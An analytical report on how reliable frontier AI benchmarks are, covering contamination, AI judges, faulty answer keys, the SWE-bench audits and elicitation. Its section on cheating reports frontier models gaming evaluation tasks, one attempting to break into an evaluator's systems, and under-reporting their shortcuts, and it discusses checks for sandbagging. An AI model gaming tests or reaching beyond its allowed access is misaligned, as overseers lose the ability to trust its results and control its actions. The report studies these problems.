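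These corrections are tiny. Anthropic made slightly larger ones to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose single-agent BrowseComp score dropped from 74.72 to 74.01 percent after the detector flagged nine more solutions. None of these corrections would change a customer's mind, but they show that a lab can count this kind of contamination and correct for it. However, a detector misses any contamination it can't recognise, and for both models Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration.

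*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each set-up, it checked whether answers could have reached the model through training, through a search during the test, or through the harness. It could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 cases (three routes for each of nine set-ups). Ruling one out required complete evidence, and records were often missing, so this does not mean that answers leaked in every case. The paper confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the harness.

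Cheating by searching was possible. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches about tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Seven led directly to the solution and another 23 led to part of it.

### Anthropic's memorisation filter

The SWE-bench benchmarks consist of real bugs in public software, so the solutions are public too, and filtering the training data can't be expected to catch every copy. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also checked the model's answers for signs of memorization. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the official one.

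Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted solution with the official one and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the model under test had memorised it. Word-for-word matches in code counted as evidence if other approaches would have worked, and so did distinctive comments. Anthropic told the auditing model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. Anthropic treated a problem as possibly memorised if either method flagged any attempt by any of the compared models.

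Anthropic recalculated the scores across the whole range of cutoffs because any single cutoff would have been arbitrary. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. At the reference cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

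Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. The evidence supports this fairly well, since the improvement also appeared on private tests, but it is weaker evidence that memorisation did not inflate the scores themselves. A model that remembered where a fault was, or the general idea of the repair, could write its own code and pass the filter. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems, because its pass rate held steady when the flagged problems were added back, while the older models' pass rates fell. The main results table still gives the unfiltered scores. Although the filter found signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks, the card elsewhere describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage".

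Anthropic left another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the Mythos Preview card entirely and explained why. MMMU-Pro tests understanding of images from university-level courses, and a large fraction of those images had entered the training data through textbooks and homework-help sites. The few questions that could easily be rewritten were about charts, and a test of those alone would have been biased.

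This is a clear case of a measurement problem changing what a lab does, though dropping this benchmark may have been easier for Anthropic than dropping one on which its models led. Two months earlier, it had reported 73.9 percent for Opus 4.6 on MMMU-Pro, behind 79.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 81 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### When contamination can be detected at all

Outsiders can't search a lab's training data and have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how much they can hope to find. A detector gives each item a score, and *e* is the gap between its average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. With *m* items, a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has an 80 percent chance of detecting contamination only if the share of seen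 items is at least about

2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

For a benchmark of 500 items and an *e* of 0.5, 22 percent of the questions would have to have leaked before the audit could be expected to detect it. Detecting half that share takes four times as many items. If the model behaves identically on seen and unseen questions, *e* is zero and no behavioural audit will find anything, however many items it uses. A report of "no evidence of contamination" may therefore mean that the benchmark is clean, or only that the audit was too weak to detect leaked questions.

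The formula is a rough guide. In experiments on small open models, Shihab and colleagues found that an *e* measured beforehand predicted how an audit's power would grow with its size. But the sample sizes the formula recommended failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks, and the researchers had to simulate the actual audit to get usable sizes. Measuring *e* also requires two comparable sets of items, one that the model is known to have seen and one that it is known not to have seen, which outsiders rarely have for a frontier model.

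Yang and colleagues ran into the same limit on SWE-bench Verified. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only a description of each fault and asked it to name the files that needed changing. One of its top three guesses was right for 71 percent of 100 benchmark tasks and 61 percent of 100 similar repairs from the same software projects that were not in the benchmark. The 95 percent interval for the ten-point gap ran from −3 to 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance rather than memorization. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-4.1 had seen the comparison repairs, which would make the gap smaller than the true effect of memorization.

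### How far each lab has gone

Anthropic has handled contamination more carefully on some benchmarks than on others. It acknowledged possible contamination of the AIME but kept reporting the score. It measured memorisation on SWE-bench and reported the result, corrected its BrowseComp scores, and dropped MMMU-Pro. But it left the mathematics benchmark unchecked in the Fable 5.1 card, which came five months after the Mythos Preview card.

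OpenAI was the first of the three to act, dropping benchmarks in 2020 and again in 2023. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its own probe had found contamination, and rebuilt ExploitBench later that year. Its routine reporting is less impressive. When OpenAI describes Astra's training data, it mentions filtering to reduce personal information but not removing test questions. It may well have removed them, but the GPT-3 paper told readers more about how OpenAI handled test questions in the training data.

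Google also reached the last stage early. Its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models left out results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, after an analysis of leaked data. Google also introduced a private coding test to avoid questions already on the web. Some of the evidence on its newer models comes from a rival's results on altered CharXiv questions, which suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't relying on memory on that test but don't show what Google itself checks.

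The delay has varied more by type of contamination than by lab. Rephrased questions were still getting through Anthropic's filters two years after the Berkeley group showed that they would. Anthropic responded faster to the problem of models finding answers by searching, which researchers at Scale AI described in August 2025. By February 2026, it was blocking websites, reviewing transcripts and correcting scores. This is probably partly because a lab can block a website and rerun a few questions in an afternoon, but has to find rephrased questions among trillions of words before training starts.

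## Unreliable graders: AI judges, faulty answer keys and scores won by cheating

A benchmark that no model has seen can still give a wrong score if its grader makes mistakes. Many benchmarks use a program that compares answers with a fixed key or runs tests on the model's code. A program applies the same rule every time, so a faulty rule will misgrade the same kind of answer every time. People can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but they are slow and expensive, and two people may interpret the same marking scheme differently. An AI judge is nearly as cheap as a program and nearly as flexible as a person, but it has its own biases. Any of these graders may also pass work that broke the rules of the test.

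### What AI judges prefer

Researchers began using language models as graders on a large scale in 2023 and soon found faults. Zheng and colleagues reported that year that judges favoured longer answers regardless of quality. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that judges tended to give their own output higher marks. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recounts both findings. The order in which a judge reads the answers can also affect its marks.

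Some developers now design around these biases. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on the security of mobile networks, used a judge from a different model family than the models being graded, and always showed it the reference answer before the candidate's. This fixed order treats all candidates alike, but any effect it has remains in every score.

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a person. That doesn't reveal whether the disagreements are random slips or a consistent preference, such as a liking for one company's models. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a statistical framework in July 2025 that separates the two. For answers marked from 1 to 10, its simplest version is

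φ = β₀ + β₁*G*

Here *G* is +1 if the AI judge gave the mark and −1 if a person did, and φ is an underlying score that the statistical model converts into a mark. The difference between the two graders is 2β₁, so a negative value means that the judge is stricter. Researchers can add a term for the AI model that wrote the answer to compare models while allowing for the judge's strictness. A term for pairings of judge and model shows whether the judge favours its own family, and a term for length shows whether it gives longer answers higher marks. The method gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

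Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their paper doesn't show how biased any real judge is. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends checking a judge on the specific task it will grade.

### Correcting a judge's errors

When a judge marks answers simply right or wrong, its errors shift the score in a predictable way. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers are truly correct. The judge accepts a share *a* of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and a share *b* of the wrong ones (its false-pass rate). The observed pass rate is then

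*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If a model gets 50 percent of answers right, this judge gives it a score of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60 percent. A model that gets 90 percent right scores 84 percent. The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger model's, which shrinks a 40-point gap to 24 points. The two kinds of error cancel out only for a model that gets 75 percent right.

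Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

*p* = (observed rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

A lab can estimate *a* and *b* by having people grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers, and human grading shows that it accepted 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50 percent. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 60. The raw score of 60 has a much narrower interval, from 57 to 63, but it excludes the corrected score. Grading more answers by hand would narrow the corrected interval. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample first to find out whether correct or wrong answers contribute more to the uncertainty, and then grading more of that kind.

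The correction can go badly wrong if a lab reuses one human-graded sample for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how well judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one judge's *a* − *b* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's; zero would mean the judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the correction divides by *a* − *b*, a small value magnifies any error. In one comparison, using a shared sample led to the confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. Since system cards compare models, a lab would need people to grade some answers from each model, at least until it had established that the judge graded each model's answers equally well.

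False alarms matter most when a lab is counting something rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the GPT-5.6 Sol model's replies would be graded as violating its harassment policy. If the automatic grader wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would produce about 10 false alarms per 100,000, more than the entire forecast rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and it mainly compares the new model's forecast with the previous model's. That comparison cancels out the false alarms only if the grader makes them equally often for both models.

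### Answer keys that reward the wrong thing

A fixed answer key can be wrong, although it has no bias toward long answers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in how they graded outcomes, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

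The clearest failure was in the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer service. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. But the grader also accepted empty replies to these tasks. An agent that returned only empty replies scored 38 percent, higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

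Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, without completing any of them. This is a worst case, and published SWE-Lancer scores were not necessarily that far out. They estimated that the grader overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and by 5.2 percent on WebArena, a test of using websites. Faulty tests also affect SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist for benchmark makers, which includes providing evidence that an AI judge agrees with people. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate by 33 points. An error of that size could matter a great deal in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

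A faulty answer key can also mark down a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way to help a customer on a test whose key expected a refusal, so the benchmark counted it as a failure, according to Anthropic's account in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Anthropic has corrected some answer keys itself. GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over very long inputs, gave a model zero for correctly answering that no items matched. For the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, Anthropic changed the scoring to give that answer full marks, reworded an ambiguous question and fixed 24 wrong answers in the key for the shorter problems. It printed the old and new scoring rules side by side so that readers can judge the changes. On this benchmark, the finding that answer keys can be faulty went through all four stages of uptake.

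Anthropic disclosed less about WebArena. Seven months after Zhu and colleagues criticised the benchmark's text matching, Anthropic reported scores from the official grader. It had replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader's AI judge and rewritten the judge's prompt. It did not discuss the text-matching faults, though the benchmark's makers may have fixed them by then.

Even one bad question can create a difference between labs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one model from each of six labs on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Each model answered each question six times, three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection. For one question, the answer key required a detail that the question had not asked for. Twelve of the 36 attempts passed because they included the detail anyway.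 All twelve came from three labs' models, and the other three models scored zero. One question in 41 is worth up to 2.4 points, and only 6.5 points separated the best and worst models when they had just the relevant documents.

Two other questions were faulty when checked against their own source documents. Four of the six models did clearly worse when they had to search the whole collection, but that number fell to two when these questions were excluded.

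Sánchez also graded 84 answers by hand without knowing which model had written them or how the program had marked them. The program's main fault was rejecting correct answers in unlisted forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". An automated second grader was too lenient in 4 of the 34 cases where it overruled a fail. The audit was small, and one person did all the human grading. But rerunning the program would never have exposed the bad questions, because it gave the same marks each time.

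### When the model cheats

A correct answer is also poor evidence of ability if the model broke the rules to get it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task does not, or should not, permit. It uses the term without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1 percent. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in how companies train them. In the most serious case, a model faced a task that a configuration error had made impossible. It tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off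 a security alert, but did no damage.

AISI found these attempts with an AI monitor, which is itself an AI judge and can make mistakes. Staff repeatedly revised the monitor to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds.

Asking the models was less reliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Anthropic reports something similar about Mythos 5, which fairly often reasons about being graded but doesn't always put this into words. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results. It believes undetected cheating hasn't inflated those results, but it can't be certain, because a reviewer may not recognise a new way of cheating.

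Transcripts can also reveal errors in the other direction. In a review of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts, published in October 2025, AISI found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as ordinary failures, so it was a poor measure of whether the model could do the tasks.

Testers who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

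| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Assumption about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model would have succeeded |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid rewarding misconduct. But this may underestimate what a dangerous model could do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Excluding the cheated attempts instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best solution would be to close the loophole and rerun the task, as Anthropic did with some leaked BrowseComp questions, but that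 is harder when the tasks are long and the model keeps finding new loopholes.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Cheating had therefore made METR, an outside evaluator, more dependent on OpenAI's own test results. METR nevertheless reached the last stage of uptake for this lesson, since it stopped trusting a measurement that it could have published as 11.3 hours under its usual rule.

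### How far labs check their graders

OpenAI has made a substantial correction for answer length in HealthBench, its test of medical advice. The test awards points for each listed item an answer covers, so longer answers have more chances to score. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before the adjustment but lost by 50.9 to 57.7 after it, because its answers were about 45 percent longer.

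This lesson has changed how OpenAI compares its models. It reports each score with and without an adjustment for length, and leads with the adjusted one. GPT-5.6 Sol writes much shorter answers than GPT-5, and the adjustment cuts its deficit on HealthBench from 7.5 points to 0.7. Padding an answer is an easy way to raise a score, so the adjustment is defensible, but OpenAI had little reason to resist a change that favours its newer model.

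Anthropic is fairly open about which models do its grading. It named Sonnet 4.5 as the grader of Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and it printed the grader prompt for another test, BrowseComp-Plus, in the Opus 4.5 card. Readers can therefore see that one Claude model was grading another on Humanity's Last Exam. Self-preference probably matters little there, because the judge can compare each response with a reference answer, but it would matter more for essays or advice. Anthropic included a self-preference evaluation in the Opus 4.6 card, but it gave no error rates for Sonnet 4.5 alongside the exam result, so readers can't correct the score for grading errors.

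Anthropic's staff do check some of the judges' verdicts, as they did with the flagged transcripts from Humanity's Last Exam. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from the card describing a similar check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, and a researcher reviewed those with suspicious scores. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

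Reviewing only the flagged transcripts catches the judge's false alarms but not the cases it missed. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers would also have to read a sample of the transcripts it cleared, or test it on known cases, as AISI did with its monitor. Anthropic has therefore reached the third stage on cheating, where it has published corrections to its scores, but is only partway through the second stage on the accuracy of its judges.

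Software for this is already available to labs. Dubois and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both released code with their papers, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) added a tool from the research organisation RAND. The harder part is human grading. Grading a few hundred answers per model is modest work for school-level questions, but few people are qualified to grade expert-level biology or mathematics.

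## SWE-bench: one coding benchmark followed from release to retraction

OpenAI repaired the coding benchmark SWE-bench in 2024, abandoned the repaired version in February 2026, and in July withdrew its support for the replacement it had recommended. These announcements and several earlier warnings can be dated, so we can work out how long each lesson took to have an effect.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

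Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. Each task is based on a problem that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set failed before the official fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the model solved the problem. The other passed both before and after, so it checks whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

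The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and a different but equally good fix can fail them. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a setting has no effect. The hidden test requires the library to display a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act autonomously, and it worried that unfair tests were making the models look less capable than they were. It hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks. Three of them looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified.

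GPT-4o's best score doubled, from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI had outside help with this repair. It worked with the SWE-bench team and credited Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults. The corrected version came out less than a year after the original benchmark.

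Two problems remained. The reviewers rated how likely each task's tests were to reject a good solution, but they could report tests that would accept a bad one only in a comment. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, but it did not measure how much this mattered until much later.

### The audit of February 2026

Labs kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after Zhu and colleagues criticised its tests in 2025. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

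OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

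In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, tries to load a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails. In 26 tasks, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one official fix to the mathematics library SymPy dealt with three problems at once. The task description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

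The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because they were likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4 percent of the full 500 were faulty. The share could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have had tests that were too lenient.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required adding a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

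To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get details from each model. Another model judged how much each answer revealed beyond what was in the question.

All three models had memorised at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the official fix to one task after seeing a short piece of its description. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

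This is convincing evidence that models from all three labs had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no count of the memorised tasks. GPT-5's questions could also have given away answers, although OpenAI used a second judge to check the worst cases for this.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Until better tests existed, it recommended SWE-bench Pro.

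### SWE-bench Pro, from recommendation to retraction

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro and found fewer and milder cases than on Verified. It reported no audit of Pro's tests, although faulty tests were one of its two reasons for abandoning Verified.

A programmer who had used Claude to help audit 100 random Pro tasks objected the next day. The programmer agreed that Verified was broken but urged readers not to switch to Pro, calling it much worse. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Other tests were impossible for a correct solution to pass. One passed only if the software reported that the number 3 was in a list that did not contain it, because the developers' original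 code had made that mistake. Someone else later audited the full set, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

Pro spread anyway. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro and explained why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. While setting up the tests, CAIS found that a model could look up the official fix in a project's version history or download the repaired code from the internet. It blocked both routes in its own copy of the benchmark and warned that other copies might still allow them.

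In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, moving it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI published its own audit of Pro in early July. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement.

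OpenAI and the programmer disagreed about which fault was most common. The agents found lenient tests in only 4.1 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers in only 9.4 percent. But OpenAI may have missed some, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts bad solutions produces few failures.

The retraction did OpenAI little commercial harm, because its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6 percent on Pro, far behind the 80.3 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Outsiders had already found the same kinds of faults as the audit, so OpenAI's low score is no reason to doubt the audit.

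### Scores above the ceiling

If nobody could fairly solve the 82 faulty tasks in Verified, a perfect programmer would solve the other 418 and score 83.6 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95 percent for Fable 5 and 95.5 percent for Mythos 5.

Lenient tasks don't lower the ceiling for Pro, because their tests don't stop anyone from passing. The agents counted 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them lenient, which leaves 170 that should block a fair solution. The ceiling is therefore 561 out of 731, or 76.7 percent. By the engineers' count, it is about 75 percent.

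| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that should block a fair solution | 82 | about 170 |
| Ceiling | 83.6% | 76.7% |
| Score of Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Blocked tasks it must have passed | at least 59 (about 73%) | at least 26 (about 15%) |

The last row assumes that Mythos 5 solved every sound task. If it failed any of them, it must have passed more of the blocked tasks.

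Recall would explain such scores. A model trained on the official fix can reproduce the function name or warning that the hidden tests expect. GPT-5.2's recall of "edit_only" is a clear example. The gap between the two benchmarks is also consistent with recall, since the probe found much more memorisation on Verified than on Pro. In April, however, Anthropic's memorisation filter had flagged only 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each benchmark.

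A model might also guess what the tests require. "get_annotation" is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a model that has learned a project's conventions may well choose it. Guessing the exact wording of a warning is much harder. Anthropic's scores are averages over five attempts, so guessing could explain them only if the model guessed correctly most of the time.

Or perhaps many of the 82 tasks were never impossible, and 83.6 percent was not a true ceiling. OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but it had chosen ones that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A stronger model might do so regularly. In the SymPy task, for example, a careful programmer asked to fix one fault might notice the other two and fix them as well.

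Models may also have copied the fixes on Pro, since CAIS and Artificial Analysis both found that models could access them during the test. A modest number of mistakes in OpenAI's audit could also account for the small excess over Pro's ceiling.

The most likely explanation for the scores on Verified is a mixture of recall and tasks that were hard but not impossible. A lab could test this by publishing its pass rate on the 82 faulty tasks separately and checking whether the successful solutions contain details that appear only in the official fix. Without that, a score of 95 percent is poor evidence that a model programs better than one that scores 90 percent. It also doesn't show that the model is weak, and scores on newer benchmarks rose over the same period too.

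### Who kept the scores

OpenAI followed its own advice on Verified. R&D World's (2026) comparison of model launches has no Verified score for GPT-5.5, though it has one for every Claude model it lists.

Anthropic was slower to drop Verified. It included both Verified and Pro in its card for Claude Opus 4.5, three months before OpenAI recommended Pro, and kept reporting both after the February audit.

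| Anthropic's card (2026) | Verified | Pro | Description of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 93.9% | 77.8% | "no public ground-truth leakage" |
| Fable 5, 9 June | 95.0% | 80.0% | "reduced public ground-truth leakage" |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 96.0% | 79.2% | "reduced public ground-truth leakage" |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Not reported | 81.2% | No mention of leakage |

The wording about leaked answers became more modest and then disappeared, so someone at Anthropic was probably paying attention to the problem. But the coding sections of the June, July and September cards don't mention either of OpenAI's audits. In June and July, Anthropic still described the Verified tasks as "verified by human engineers as solvable", months after OpenAI had found that engineers could not fairly solve at least 82 of them.

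In June, Anthropic referred readers to its earlier checks for memorisation. That spring, it had also added a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, saying that some SWE-bench problems showed signs of memorisation but that the model kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when they were excluded. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still advertised the full 64.3 percent on Pro and did not identify the affected problems.

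Anthropic published the Opus 5 card about two weeks after OpenAI's retraction. The card no longer listed Verified in the summary table and mentioned it only in the text, but Pro was still the table's first row. Two weeks may have been too short to change a nearly finished card, but that excuse does not apply to the Fable 5.1 card in September, which dropped Verified without explanation and again put Pro first, with no warning about broken tasks.

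Anthropic may have dropped Verified because of OpenAI's audit, or because scores of 96 percent leave little room to show improvement. Anthropic does sometimes explain such decisions. In the June card, it said it would stop reporting GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the benchmark was saturated.

Anthropic also knew that hidden tests can be unfair, since it warned about DeepSWE's tests in the same September card. Fable 5.1 had scored 67.4 percent on DeepSWE, slightly below the 69.7 percent Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in July, while its score on Pro was a record for Anthropic. The warning about DeepSWE was justified, but a warning about Pro was at least as necessary.

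There is little evidence of how Google responded to either audit. Anthropic's June table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6 percent on Verified and 54.2 percent on Pro. Anthropic took its rivals' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards, so Google's response can't be inferred from these scores.

### How long the warnings waited

OpenAI predicted in August 2024 that the Verified tasks would end up in models' training data, and published its measurements of this 18 months later. OpenAI's audit of the tests came about seven months after Zhu and colleagues criticized them. The warning about Pro went unanswered for about four and a half months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both reported Pro scores when launching models.

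OpenAI published each audit together with its decision to stop trusting the benchmark, but the delay inside the company may have been longer. It chose the 138 Verified tasks based on how o3, a model from April 2025, performed on them, so that part of the work could have begun many months before February 2026. The contamination probe must have been more recent, because it included Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. OpenAI had also been reporting Pro scores for some months before it explained what was wrong with Verified.

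Some of the delay is understandable, because careful audits take a lot of work. Reviewing each of 1,699 tasks three times in 2024 took more than 5,000 reviews. Engineers did at least 828 more for their part of the Verified audit and 1,430 for their part of the Pro audit. An outsider's list of bad examples doesn't show how common the faults are, and a lab may reasonably want to know that before it abandons a benchmark.

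The expense is a weaker excuse for recommending Pro in the first place. OpenAI could have checked a small sample first, as the outside programmer did with Claude's help within a day of the announcement. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a random sample of 20 would have included six broken ones on average, and the chance of it including none would have been less than one in a thousand.

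## Elicitation: how tests understate what a model can do

Unfair tests in the original SWE-bench hid some of what models could do, but a model can also fall short on a fair test if the tester gives it poor prompts, too few tools or too little time. Passing shows that the model can do the task, provided that it didn't remember the answer or cheat, but failing shows that it lacks the ability only if the elicitation was good enough. This matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, because labs cite a model's failures as evidence that it is safe to release.

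Elicitation has several parts, and a bad choice in any of them can make a capable model fail.

| Part | What the tester decides | How a capable model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to describe the task, and whether to include worked examples | It misreads the task or puts the answer in the wrong format |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code, search the web or use special software | It has to do by hand what a real user would do with a program |
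| Harness | How the software returns results to the model and handles long tasks | It loses track of its earlier work |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and whether the best one counts | It fails once at something it can often do |
| Token budget | How much text the model may read and write | The test stops it halfway |
| Fine-tuning | Whether to train the model further on similar tasks | It has the knowledge but not the practice |
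| Safeguards | Whether to test a version that refuses harmful requests | It refuses |

### One attempt or ten

Suppose that a model has a chance *p* of solving a task each time it tries, and that one try doesn't affect the next. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

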